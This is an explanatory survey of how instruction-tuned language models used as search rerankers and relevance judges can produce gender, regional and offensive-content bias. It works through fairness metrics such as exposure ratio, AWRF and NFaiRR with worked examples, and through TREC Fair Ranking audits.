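# Social bias and offensive results when instruction-tuned language models rank search results

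## How language models rank documents, and what can go wrong

A search engine answers a query with an ordered list of documents. Readers give most of their attention to the top of the list, so the order determines what they read and, where the documents describe people, who gets noticed. Since 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly set this order with instruction-tuned models, which are language models trained first on a very large body of text and then to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Such a model can rank passages when asked to sort them by relevance, even if it has had no training on search data. These models now also grade documents in place of human assessors and write answers from search results.

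Language models that rank search results can harm people in ways that accuracy tests do not reveal. They may rank documents about women or people from outside Europe below equally relevant documents about men or Europeans, and they may place hateful text near the top.

In the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a competition run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams built search systems that had to be both accurate and fair. The intended users were Wikipedia volunteers, who organise themselves into WikiProjects, each covering one subject, and search for articles that need work. One query was "Agriculture". In a public work log that leila (2019) opened at the Wikimedia Foundation, *Co-organize Fair Ranking Track at TREC 2021*, WikiProject Agriculture is paired with the search words agriculture, crops, livestock, forests and farming. If the collection holds short biographies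 of female and male agronomists, all equally relevant to the project, editors who work down the list will improve the biographies at the top and may never reach the rest. A group that editors overlook stays badly covered, so the track's organisers, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, wanted articles about every group to get a fair chance of being seen.

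### From the first search to the final order

A language model is too slow to read a whole collection for every query, so most systems work in two stages. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) describes these stages as they stood in late 2026. A fast first search picks out tens or hundreds of documents, called the candidate pool. It may use BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, or an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Some systems use both. A reranker then compares each candidate with the query much more carefully and puts the best on top.

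In the example, BM25 would retrieve biographies that mention crops, livestock or farming. It might miss an agronomist whose biography mentions only soil chemistry and wheat rust, and a reranker could not add her because it only reorders the biographies BM25 retrieved.

### What the model reads and what it returns

*A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares, under the same conditions, the four common ways of prompting a language model to rank documents.

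In pointwise ranking, the system gives the model the query and one biography and asks whether the biography is relevant, yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the system can use the probability of "yes" as a score and sort the biographies by it. Ranking 100 candidates takes 100 calls, which can run at the same time, and no biography affects another's score. A variant scores each biography by how likely the model is to produce the query, such as "Agriculture", after reading it. Both versions need access to the model's probabilities, which GPT-4's provider, for example, did not offer when Zhuang and colleagues wrote.

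In pairwise ranking, the model is given two biographies and asked which is more relevant. Qin, Liu and Bendersky (2024) proposed this method in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* because they thought that off-the-shelf models did not fully understand the pointwise and listwise versions of the task. Comparing every pair of 100 candidates in both orders takes 9,900 calls, though a sorting algorithm that looks only for the best ten reduces this to about 70. Setwise ranking speeds up the sorting by having the model pick the most relevant of three or more documents at each step. Pairwise prompts are also useful for studying bias. Given a woman and a man with equally relevant biographies, the model has to put one of them first, and over many such pairs any preference for one group becomes visible.

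Listwise ranking puts a whole group of numbered biographies into one prompt. The model writes back an order, such as 2 > 3 > 1, with no scores attached. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, introduced this format under the name RankGPT. ChatGPT could not take 100 passages at once, so they added a sliding window that works from the bottom of the list upwards. With eight biographies, a window of four and a step of two, the process runs like this:

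1. The model orders the biographies in places 5 to 8.
2. The window moves up two places. The two best from the previous call now compete with the biographies in places 3 and 4.
3. The window moves up again, and the model orders places 1 to 4.

The last biography on the list can reach the top only if the model places it in the upper half of every window on the way. For 100 candidates, Sun, Yan and colleagues used a window of 20 and a step of 10, which takes nine calls. With these settings, a biography that starts last must place well in all nine calls, whereas one that starts in the top ten is ranked only once. If the model slightly prefers men's biographies, a woman's biography that starts last could be held back by that preference at any of the nine calls.

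The wording of the prompt also affects how a model ranks documents. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, tested instruction-tuned models from three families with 768 pointwise prompts, 48 pairwise, 288 listwise and 144 setwise. The prompts varied in their instructions, output format and order of query and passages, and some added a role for the model to play, a "please" or a threat of punishment. The wording sometimes affected accuracy more than the choice among the four ranking methods did. The result of a bias test may therefore not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

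### The relevance judge

To evaluate a ranking, researchers need to know which documents are relevant. Traditionally, human assessors labeled the documents, which was expensive. A relevance judge is a language model that does this labeling instead. The best-known prompt for it comes from *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source reproduction of a method used for Microsoft's Bing search engine. The model reads one query and one passage and returns a whole number from 0 to 3, where 0 means the passage has "nothing to do with the query" and higher grades mean a better match.

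This kind of grading looks much like pointwise ranking, but the grades can be reused. A ranker's score sorts one list, while researchers can use a judge's grades to evaluate every ranker they test on the same collection, and developers can train new rankers on them. Suppose a judge gave male agronomists a 3 and equally relevant women a 2. A ranker that put the men first would then score as more accurate than one that treated both alike. Language models already grade documents on a large scale. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o used the UMBRELA prompt to grade passages for 301 topics, about 360 passages each, while human assessors covered 86 topics under three different procedures. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) ran the same prompt on other models, including small open ones.

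### The rankers of 2026

RankGPT is now outdated. Gruber puts the cost of reranking with GPT-4 in that system at $0.596 per query, far too much for an ordinary search engine. Limits on input length have also eased. *Re³Rank* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna all 50 candidates in one prompt, without windows, and asked for the ten most useful. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still used windows to rerank 20 candidates, and found windows of five slower and less accurate than windows of ten because the model received fewer candidates at a time.

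Dedicated rerankers were in wide use in late 2026. Their developers train them for relevance, and many read the query together with one document and return a score. Cohere and Voyage AI sell such models as online services, while anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 Reranker and NVIDIA's Nemotron reranker. Several rerankers were built from general language models with billions of parameters, so they may also retain some of what those models had already learned.

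Some rerankers, such as Rank1, write out their reasoning about each document before judging it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) contrasts Rank1 with TFRank, which learns to reason during training but saves time in use by returning only a score.

Decision models, the newest type, appeared in September 2026. They answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability for each answer and write no text. A system can ask about one passage at a time, which is pointwise ranking, or list all the candidates as options in one question, which is close to setwise ranking. By 13 November the online marketplace OpenRouter listed 35 decision models. In Gruber's tests, the best of them ranked documents as accurately as the best commercial rerankers. One of these top decision models cost about $1 per thousand queries, compared with roughly $600 for GPT-4 in 2023. At that price a search engine can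 afford to rerank every query, and any bias in the model then reaches all of the search engine's users.

### Four kinds of harm

The list of agronomists can go wrong in four ways, and a system may suffer from one without the others.

Unequal exposure affects the people in the documents. Exposure is the attention a document can expect from its position in the list. If men's biographies fill the top of the page and equally relevant women's biographies fill the bottom, the women get less exposure. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) reports a real geographic example. For a query about types of sailboat, seven of BM25's top ten articles came from the United States, although the collection also held relevant articles from Sweden, Israel, New Zealand and elsewhere. The share of exposure each group should get is a matter of judgement. It could be based on the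 group's share of the relevant documents or its share in the world, and the two may differ greatly.

A second harm is to the person searching. *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) sets the standard that the list should stay the same when only a sensitive attribute of the user, such as gender, changes. To check this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, wrote one version of their prompt that described the users only as WikiProject coordinators and another that also gave their gender or region. Models can infer such attributes from user names and email addresses even when the prompt does not state them, according to a survey by Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*.

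A ranker can cause either of these harms without the other. If it puts men first for everybody, it treats all searchers alike but is unfair to the women in the documents. If it shows women first to female editors and men first to male editors, exposure balances out on average when the two groups of editors are the same size, but two people with the same question get different answers because of their sex. Some differences between users' results are fair. *MemRerank* (2026) reranks products using a stored summary of a shopper's preferences, and an editor who has asked for women scientists in the past may be glad to see more of them. Personalization becomes a problem when the system guesses a preference from the user's group alone.

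Hateful or demeaning documents can also reach the top, because ranking prompts usually ask only about relevance. Gruber's yes-or-no question, for example, counts a passage as relevant if it has information that answers, supports or contradicts the query. A model that follows this instruction may well give the top rank in a search about agriculture to a pamphlet arguing that women are unfit to run farms. Whether that is wrong depends partly on the searcher. A historian of prejudice might be looking for this text, but an editor looking for articles to improve has no use for it. Crude content filters, meanwhile, can block harmless searches. Google's filter blocked 6.8% of all the queries that Gruber sent to the decision model Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidates, although these came from well-known and harmless test collections. Each request contained all the candidates for a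 query, so the searcher lost the whole list whenever a request was blocked.

The remaining harm is offensive text that the model writes itself. A decision model cannot cause this harm because it writes no text, but it might appear in the reasons that a reranker like Rank1 gives for its verdicts, for example if the model dismissed a woman's research as help for her husband. Samuel and colleagues warn that biases from pretraining could surface in such reasons and make a skewed ranking look well argued. The risk is greater in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model writes an answer from the top-ranked documents.

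This is also why the other three harms are easy to miss. A ranker mostly returns an order, a set of scores or a list of numbers, and a filter that looks for insults will find none in an output like "2 > 3 > 1". A system can rank the women's biographies low, give different users different lists and put the pamphlet first without producing any offensive words. To notice these harms, someone has to know which group each document describes, repeat the query as a different user, or read the documents.

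### Where bias can enter

Pretraining text is the most obvious source of bias. Dai and colleagues note that it contains discriminatory and offensive passages and covers some groups too little. They also say that models tend to rank highly what was already popular in their training text. If that text mentions far more male agronomists than female ones, a model may treat men as the more typical answer to "Agriculture", even if the text contains no insults about women.

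Instruction tuning can reduce bias or pass it on. Dai and colleagues list it among the methods that have made models fairer. But RankZephyr, an open listwise reranker, learned to rank by imitating rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so any bias in those rankings was part of its training data.

Human relevance labels can mislead both training and testing. In the Fair Ranking data for 2022, an article counted as relevant to a project if the project's volunteers had tagged it. If they had tagged a smaller share of the articles about female agronomists than of those about male agronomists, a ranker that placed the untagged women high would score lower on accuracy, and a ranker trained on the same tags would learn to leave them out.

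Later ranking steps can only use documents in the candidate pool. Ekstrand and colleagues note that Wikipedia's coverage is biased and that a search cannot return articles that have not been written. The first search narrows the pool further. Samuel and colleagues found that the groups at the top had nearly the same exposure after reranking as before, so reranking is likely to leave an imbalance from the first search in place.

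Finally, the order of the documents in the prompt can affect the ranking. Dai and colleagues describe models that favour the beginning or end of a list and neglect its middle. The effect differs greatly between models. When Gruber shuffled the candidates in one test collection, the accuracy of a decision model called Drex Max fell by two thirds, while that of Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. Gruber sees no harm in this for a working search engine, since the first search has already put the candidates in a sensible order. But it is a concern for fairness, because if the first search lists men above women, a model that relies on the order it receives will do the same, even if it has no gender preference of its own. To separate the effect of order from the model's own preferences in their pairwise test, Wang and colleagues gave the model every pair twice, once with each document first.

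## How bias and offence in a ranking are measured

Suppose a search for "Agriculture" returns biographies of ten equally relevant agronomists, with five women at ranks 2, 5, 7, 8 and 10 and five men at the other ranks. The list can be rated almost perfectly fair or as unfair as possible, depending on the measure.

Statistical parity is the proportion of the protected group that reaches the top of the list minus the same proportion of the other group, so its value depends on how many places count as the top. Take a list of five women and five men, with women as the protected group. Statistical parity is 0 for the top ten, because everyone is included, −0.2 for the top five, which has two women and three men, and 0 again for the top two. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, distinguish such counts from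 exposure fairness and pairwise fairness. Exposure fairness concerns the attention each group receives, and pairwise fairness concerns whether members of one group are systematically ranked below less-qualified members of another. The paper also notes that two groups can have balanced numbers on a list while one is more visible than the other.

### Exposure and the exposure ratio

Measures of exposure start from an assumption about how quickly attention falls from one rank to the next. Wang and colleagues used a common one:

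exposure at rank r = 1 / log(1 + r)

With base-2 logarithms, the ten ranks have weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39, 0.36, 0.33, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.29. The exposure ratio compares the two groups:

exposure ratio = average exposure of the protected group / average exposure of the other group

In the example, the women's weights add up to 1.96 and the men's to 2.59. Each group has five members, so the averages are 0.39 and 0.52. The ratio is 0.76, which means the average woman gets about three quarters of the exposure of the average man. A different logarithm base would change all the weights by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same.

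If a ranker's order varies from run to run, the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the document appears at that rank. Wang and colleagues also say they focus on the "position bias of the top position" but don't explain how the calculation accounts for this, so ratios calculated by hand may not match the published ones.

A small change in the rank weights can noticeably change the ratio. Ekstrand and colleagues used 1 / log₂ max(r, 2), which gives the first two ranks the same weight. Because a woman holds rank 2, this raises the ratio for the same list from 0.76 to 0.85. Neither formula is based on observations of how that search engine's users read results.

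The ratio also has a narrow range, because logarithmic weights fall slowly. If all five men ranked above all five women, it would still be 0.54. With 200 documents split evenly between the groups, the same complete separation would give about 0.66, so a ratio of 0.95 on a long list is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. The ratio ignores relevance as well, so it would be 0.76 even if the men's biographies answered the query much better. When researchers average the ratio over many queries, lists that favour women can cancel out lists that favour men.

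### The pairwise first-place ratio

A test with pairs of documents, one from each group, also produces a ratio:

pairwise ratio = times the protected group's document came first / times the other group's document came first

The ten agronomists form 25 pairs of a woman and a man. If a model always chose the person higher on the list, women would win 8 pairs and men 17, for a ratio of 0.47. This is much lower than the exposure ratio because every pair counts equally, no matter how far apart the two people are or how near the top they rank. A pairwise test therefore does not measure how much attention anyone would lose on a real results page because of a model's preference.

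The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. For the language model Mistral-7b, Wang and colleagues report a ratio between women and men of 0.99 on whole lists and 0.42 on pairs of relevant documents. However, the pairwise ratio uses only a minority of the answers, the 24% of cases in which men came first and the 10% in which women did. It leaves out the rest, probably because the model changed its choice when the researchers swapped the two documents. Dividing those undecided cases equally between the groups would raise the ratio to 0.76, which also reflects how often the model had no clear preference.

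### AWRF and the choice of a target

Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness (AWRF) compares the groups' exposure with a target instead of comparing the groups with each other. It can handle any number of groups, and a document can belong partly to several. For the ten agronomists, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Add up the weights for each group. Women have 1.96 and men 2.59.
2. Divide by the total. Women have 43% of the exposure and men 57%.
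3. Choose a target, here 50% each.
4. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the actual shares and the target, and subtract it from 1.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If P is the actual distribution, T the target and M the average of the two, then:

JS(P, T) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ T log₂(T / M)

AWRF = 1 − JS(P, T)

Each sum runs over all groups. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no group in common. In the example it is 0.0035, so AWRF is about 0.996.

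An exposure ratio of 0.76 looks like a serious problem and an AWRF of 0.996 looks like almost none, although both are calculated from the same weights. Part of the reason is that the gap affects the ratio twice. The ratio divides the smaller share of exposure by the larger, and women's share is 7 percentage points below half while men's is 7 points above. The divergence used in AWRF grows roughly with the square of the distance from the target when that distance is small. The square of 0.07 is about 0.005, and the divergence is about 70% of that. Doubling the gap would roughly quadruple the divergence, but it would still be tiny.

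The lower end of the scale is also far from 0. With two groups and an equal target, a list with no women has an AWRF of 0.69. The table shows the scores on three measures for the example and for a list that ranks all the men first.

| Measure | Example list | All five men above all five women | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Pairwise ratio | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
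| AWRF, equal target | 0.996 | 0.984 | 1 |

Some statistical software returns the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Using the distance would change a score of 0.996 to 0.94, so a score is hard to interpret unless its publishers state which measure they used.

When there are many groups, AWRF can be low for reasons that have little to do with the ranker. If a target is spread evenly over 40 groups, ten documents that each belong to a different group can score at most 0.45, because the other 30 groups receive no exposure. For the official evaluation in 2022, Ekstrand and colleagues combined categories such as gender, region, occupation and age of topic into a space with more than 11 million dimensions. Scores from studies with different groups, cutoffs or weights are therefore not comparable. Missing labels also distort the score, because Ekstrand and colleagues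 left out documents if nothing was known about their groups. If gender were the only attribute, a list with one woman's biography and nine articles about tractors would count as giving women all the exposure.

The shares of 43% and 57% can be calculated from the list once the weights are fixed, but the target shares are a value judgement. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, describe bias as an observable characteristic of a system and fairness as a matter of its ethical implications. They add that some fairness requirements conflict, so meeting one can mean violating another.

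Ekstrand and colleagues set each group's target exposure by averaging its share of the relevant Wikipedia articles with its share of the world's population for location, or with an equal share for gender. They acknowledged that this was a compromise. They rejected using the article shares alone because a ranker could then get a perfect score by reproducing Wikipedia's existing gaps, and they rejected equal exposure for every group because it would ignore real differences in whom a topic concerns. They also had no good data on what the shares would be in a world without systemic bias.

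Suppose women are the subjects of 20% of the relevant biographies in the collection. The target for women would then be 20% under the first standard, 35% under the compromise and 50% under equality. The ten-document list scores 0.955, 0.995 and 0.996 against these targets. Women get more than twice their share of exposure by the first standard and too little by the last. AWRF has no sign, so it does not show whether women get too much or too little exposure.

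A single list also limits how fair a ranker can be, because one of two equally relevant agronomists has to come first. For a second task, Ekstrand and colleagues therefore collected 100 rankings for each query and compared each group's average exposure with a target. A system that alternated the two agronomists would give each an average weight of 0.82, instead of 1.00 for one and 0.63 for the other. This approach suits a search that many people run, but it is little help to someone who sees only one list.

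### Combining fairness with accuracy

A ranker could reach a perfect AWRF with irrelevant documents. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore multiplied it by nDCG, the standard accuracy score, which uses the same kind of rank weights:

nDCG = Σ (rank weight × relevance) / the same sum for the best possible order

M1 = AWRF × nDCG

M1 is the product of nDCG, which measures relevance, and AWRF, which measures fairness, so a low M1 does not show which of the two was low. In the 2022 competition, the run tmt5 had the highest M1, 0.363, with an nDCG of 0.724 and an AWRF of 0.499. The run with the second-highest M1, 0.325, was fairer, with an AWRF of 0.525, but its nDCG was only 0.604.

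In practice, nDCG often determines the M1 score because it varies much more than AWRF. In experiments by Samuel and colleagues, AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 while nDCG ranged from 0.247 to 1.000. A developer who looked only at M1 could triple it without making the ranking any fairer, so the two factors need to be reported separately.

### Counting gendered words

The measures above require a group label for each document. A biography usually has an obvious one, but many web passages are not about a particular person. Other measures use the words in the text instead.

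Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, worked with 32 words for each gender, such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". Their main measure, Average Rank Bias (ARB), starts with a male and a female score for each passage. In the simpler version, the male score is 1 if the passage contains any male word and 0 otherwise, and the female score works the same way. The calculation then has two steps for each query:

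1. For every rank x down to the cutoff, take the average male score of the first x passages and subtract their average female score.
2. Average these differences over all the ranks.

A positive result means the list leans male. If every biography in the example contained only words of its subject's gender, ARB would be 0.26. A plain difference over all ten documents would be 0, so the positive ARB comes from the men tending to appear earlier.

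Rekabsaz and Schedl applied ARB to 1,765 queries that mention no gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". All the rankers showed a male bias, including BM25, a formula that matches query words. The bias was stronger in the neural rankers than in BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons. For the top ten results, the simpler version of ARB was 0.031 for BM25 and 0.057 for a reranker built on the language model BERT. The finding that neural rankers can intensify gender bias comes from this study, which predates the use of instruction-tuned models as rankers. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) still used ARB and the same queries to evaluate a new ranker.

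The size of the effect is hard to interpret, partly because of how the queries were chosen. Rekabsaz and Schedl first picked the queries whose results leaned most towards either gender, then removed those that mentioned a gender. Results for the remaining queries are probably more biased than those of everyday searches. As Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge, ARB also ignores how far the whole collection leans male, and it averages signed values, so strong male and female leanings on different queries can cancel out.

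Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, proposed a measure of neutrality, NFaiRR. A document with few or no gendered words has a neutrality of 1. For all others:

neutrality = 1 − (|female share of gendered words − ½| + |male share of gendered words − ½|)

A passage with three female words and one male word has a neutrality of 0.5, and a passage with words of only one gender has 0. NFaiRR multiplies each document's neutrality by its rank weight, sums the results, and divides by the highest sum any order of a background set of documents could reach. Rekabsaz and colleagues also computed the average fairness over all possible orders of the documents, to separate the ranker's influence from the collection's. In one of their two test collections, every ranker was less fair than this average.

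NFaiRR works badly for biographies. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) gives the example of the query "who is the best football player", where every document is about one person and would have a neutrality of 0. A list with two male and two female players therefore scores 0, the worst possible result, and so does a list with four men.

Abolghasemi's alternative, TExFAIR, adds up the exposure of gendered words across the whole list and compares each gender's share with one half. If the ten biographies in the example had equally dense gendered language, the list would score 0.86. In tests of 11 rankers with two sets of queries, TExFAIR's correlation with NFaiRR was only 0.34 to 0.55.

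These tests also suggest that the 2020 finding, that neural rankers intensify gender bias, depends on the measure as well as the models. On the same 1,765 queries, Abolghasemi found that almost all the neural rankers were significantly fairer than BM25. A BERT reranker had an NFaiRR of 0.779, against 0.723 for BM25. The rankers were not identical to those of 2020, but the difference in measures may explain much of the reversal. A neural ranker can raise NFaiRR by returning more passages without gendered words, yet also raise ARB because the remaining gendered passages lean further towards men.

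### Letting a language model label the bias

Word counts fail when the words of both genders appear in a text about one person. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, give the example of a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who talked about "her sons". The male and female words balance, so the passage counts as neutral, although its subject is a boy. They proposed that a language model read each passage and label it male, female or neutral. From these labels they compute a new score, Class-wise Weighted Exposure:

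CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

Each exposure is a share of the list's total, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much neutral documents count. With α at 0.5, the ten-document list, which has no neutral documents, scores −0.07, while a list of ten neutral documents would score 0.5. The choice of α is another value judgement, and it can change which ranker comes out fairest. For one set of queries, the reranker MiniLM was the fairest when α was 0.2 or 0.5, but BERT was when α was 0.7.

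Mousavian and colleagues tested the labels by comparing them with human labels in two collections. Grep-BiasIR has 708 documents written around gender stereotypes. MSMGenderBias has 893 ordinary web passages, and three crowdworkers labelled each passage for the study. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

On Grep-BiasIR, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.27 for the word-based neutrality score. On the web passages, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best, with a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the word-based score. The differences in kappa are 0.5877 and 0.1851, which the paper reports as improvements of 58.77% and 18.51%, although they are not relative improvements.

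The evidence from ordinary passages is weaker than the headline result suggests. Of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, 12 agreed with people less than the word count did. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.33 without examples and 0.46 when it had to give reasons. Mousavian and colleagues picked the best combination and compared it with the word count on the same data, which favours the language model. Accuracy also makes the models look better than they are. Llama's best accuracy was 82%, but 636 of the 893 passages were neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have been right in 71% of cases. People agreed only moderately with each other, so some passages may not have one correct label.

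Some errors also depended on gender. On stereotyped documents, Mixtral identified 76% of the male cases and 63% of the female ones. Suppose male and female documents have equal exposure in a list and Mixtral labels all the cases it misses as neutral. The female documents would appear to receive 83% as much exposure as the male ones, and an auditor would report a bias that the ranker does not have. GPT-4o identified 92% of the female cases and 87% of the male ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified nearly equal shares of both.

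When one language model audits another, a larger sample does not remove errors that all lean in the same direction. Errors that the two models share are harder to notice. If both treat agronomists known only by their initials as men, the audit will count the women among them as men and cannot show how the ranker treats those women. An auditor from a different model family may help, but different models can learn the same stereotypes from similar text. It is safer to check the auditor against human labels for a sample of the collection under study, with error rates for each group. Mousavian and colleagues did not test how labelling errors affect a ranking's score, because they used the human labels to compute the rankers' fairness on the web passages.

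The measurement also depends on the labeller's instructions. Mousavian and colleagues defined "female" as biased towards women and "neutral" as treating both genders equally or focusing on neither. An unbiased, factual biography of a woman could easily get the label "female". For the agronomists, the label would help measure exposure but would be misleading as a sign of prejudice.

### Measuring offensive results

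Measuring offence requires a toxicity label for each document instead of a group label. The label may come from a person, a classifier trained on offensive text, or a language model with written instructions. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) covers coded language and ridicule as well as open insults, but describes academic discussion and direct quotes for analysis as "not inherently toxic". Under this policy, a pamphlet against women farmers should get a toxic label, but a history of prejudice that quotes it should not. A classifier that relies mainly on individual words might flag both.

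One way to test a ranker is to plant hateful text and see where it ends up. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted unrelated sentences, some of them hateful, into relevant passages. They then counted how often the altered passages reached the top:

R@5 = altered passages ranked in the top five / all altered passages tested

R@1 counts only first-place rankings. For relevance judges, S@3 is the share of altered passages that receive the top grade of 3, and S@2+ is the share that receive at least a 2.

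These rates measure how a system responds to planted text, not how often its users see hateful text, which also depends on how much of it the collection holds. Tamber and Lin ranked altered passages against the whole collection when they tested first-stage searches, but against 100 candidates when they tested rerankers, so the R@5 values of the two are not directly comparable. Testing whether hateful content lowers a passage's rank or grade also requires the rank or grade of the same passage without the insertion, and ideally with a harmless insertion of similar length.

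Other measures score a whole list. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, used three of them for social media feeds. If the pamphlet is at rank 3 in a list of ten otherwise harmless documents, they work as follows:

- TP-k is the harmless share of the top k. TP-5 is 0.8, and it would be the same with the pamphlet at rank 1 or rank 5.
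- PP-k is the rank of the k-th harmful document divided by the length of the list. PP-1 is 0.3, since the reader meets the pamphlet 30% of the way down.
- EWN (Exponentially Weighted Normalization) takes every position into account but gives each rank half the weight of the one above it.

To compute EWN, one adds up the weights of the ranks that hold harmless documents. If this sum is H, then:

EWN = (H − lowest possible H) / (highest possible H − lowest possible H)

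The lowest and highest values come from putting the same documents in the worst and best order. The paper's printed formula subtracts a slightly different term in the numerator, so it matches this description only when exactly half of the documents are harmful. EWN is 0.75 with the pamphlet at rank 3, and would be 0 at rank 1, 0.94 at rank 5 and 1 at rank 10.

EWN's weights fall much faster with rank than those used for exposure. Rank 5 has about 6% of the weight of rank 1, compared with 39% under the logarithmic formula. EWN therefore suits settings where people rarely look past the first few results, and it underrates harm further down the list when people do read that far. It also measures only the order of the documents. A list with one harmless document at the top and nine hateful ones below it has a perfect EWN of 1, because no other order of those documents would be better. TP-10 for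 the same list is 0.1, so the two measures need to be read together.

A ranker can also do well on all three measures by returning harmless but irrelevant documents. *Forgive or forget* (Pal, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026), a study of audio search, therefore reported both the share of top results that were harmless and how many of the clips the user wanted were harmless and appeared among those results. Its filter transcribed the clips and removed those that a toxicity classifier flagged. Evaluating any such system requires labels from another source, because a classifier used to score its own filtering will miss the same harmful clips again.

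*DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) describes a competition on health misinformation in which the organisers scored how well each ranking matched the helpful documents and how well it matched the harmful ones, then subtracted the second score from the first. One run had a helpful score of only 0.006 and a difference of −0.016, so it had found hardly any documents of either kind. A ranking with many helpful and many harmful documents could get the same difference, but it would be far more dangerous to a reader.

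## Rankings scored on collections with group labels

Computing an exposure ratio or an AWRF score for a real search system requires knowing which documents are relevant to each query and which group each document describes. Few collections include both, so the two main audits of language models as rankers, published in 2024 and 2026, both used data from the TREC Fair Ranking Track.

### The TREC Fair Ranking collections

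The TREC Fair Ranking Track began with academic search. In the 2019 task, systems reordered the abstracts of research papers and had to represent several groups of authors fairly without knowing which groups the organisers would check (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*). The track stayed with scholarly search in 2020, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), and moved to Wikipedia in 2021.

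*Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of about 6 million English articles, with 57 queries for training and 49 for evaluation. The 2022 collection has about 6.5 million articles. Each query represents a WikiProject. For the 2022 queries, the organisers used software to extract typical keywords from a project's articles, then filtered them by hand. Relevance labels for the training queries come from the projects' own tags, while human assessors judged articles for the 2021 evaluation queries.

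In 2021 the organisers announced that they would check fairness by continent, but they kept a second attribute, gender, secret until the evaluation. In 2022 they published labels for nine attributes: the gender and occupation of a biography's subject, the region an article is about, the regions its sources come from, the age of its topic, the age of the article itself, its popularity, the number of other languages it exists in and the first letter of its title. The first letter matters because editors often work through articles alphabetically and may never reach the end.

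Most labels come from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. In the 2022 overview, Ekstrand and colleagues report a gender for 99.98% of biographies, but only 74% of the people in Wikidata have a country of citizenship listed. Nobody knows whether the gaps affect some regions more than others. The organisers inferred the regions of an article's sources from web addresses and publishers. Assessors who labelled the same publisher agreed in 84% of cases.

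In 2022, the collection had about 353,000 biographies of women and 1.5 million of men. In the 2021 data, all other genders share one category with 452 biographies, which is too few for most queries. A ranker also may not have access to the information in the labels. For example, an article about a plant breeder might not mention her nationality even though Wikidata lists it.

### Whole lists ranked by early language models

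In 2024, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first fairness benchmark for language models as rankers. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, which newer models have since replaced, with MonoT5 and MonoBERT, two older rerankers trained on search data. The audit used 57 queries from 2021 and 44 from 2022. The protected group was women in the gender test, and people or topics from outside Europe in the two location tests.

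Each query came with 200 articles, some relevant and some not, from both groups. The irrelevant articles were relevant to other queries, so the candidates for "Agriculture" might include a baseball player's biography. MonoT5 and MonoBERT received the full articles, but the language models received only the titles, because Wang and colleagues expected their training data to have included Wikipedia. A biography's title is just the person's name, so a model that does not recognise an agronomist's name may still infer her gender from it, but not whether she is relevant.

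With a neutral prompt, the language models' exposure ratios were all close to 1. They ranged from 0.99 to 1.03 for gender. For location, they ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 in the 2021 data and from 0.93 to 0.96 in the 2022 data. Wang and colleagues ran each test only once and gave no margins of error.

The sliding window probably kept these ratios close to 1, so they are less reassuring than they look. Each model ranked five titles at a time, and the window moved up one place after each call. If the models made a single pass through the list, as in RankGPT, no article could end up more than four places below its starting position. At least 16 of the final top 20 must then have started in the top 20, however the model ranked the titles. The precision scores fit this explanation, since the share of relevant articles in the top 20 in the gender test ranged only from 12.2% to 12.6% across the four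 language models.

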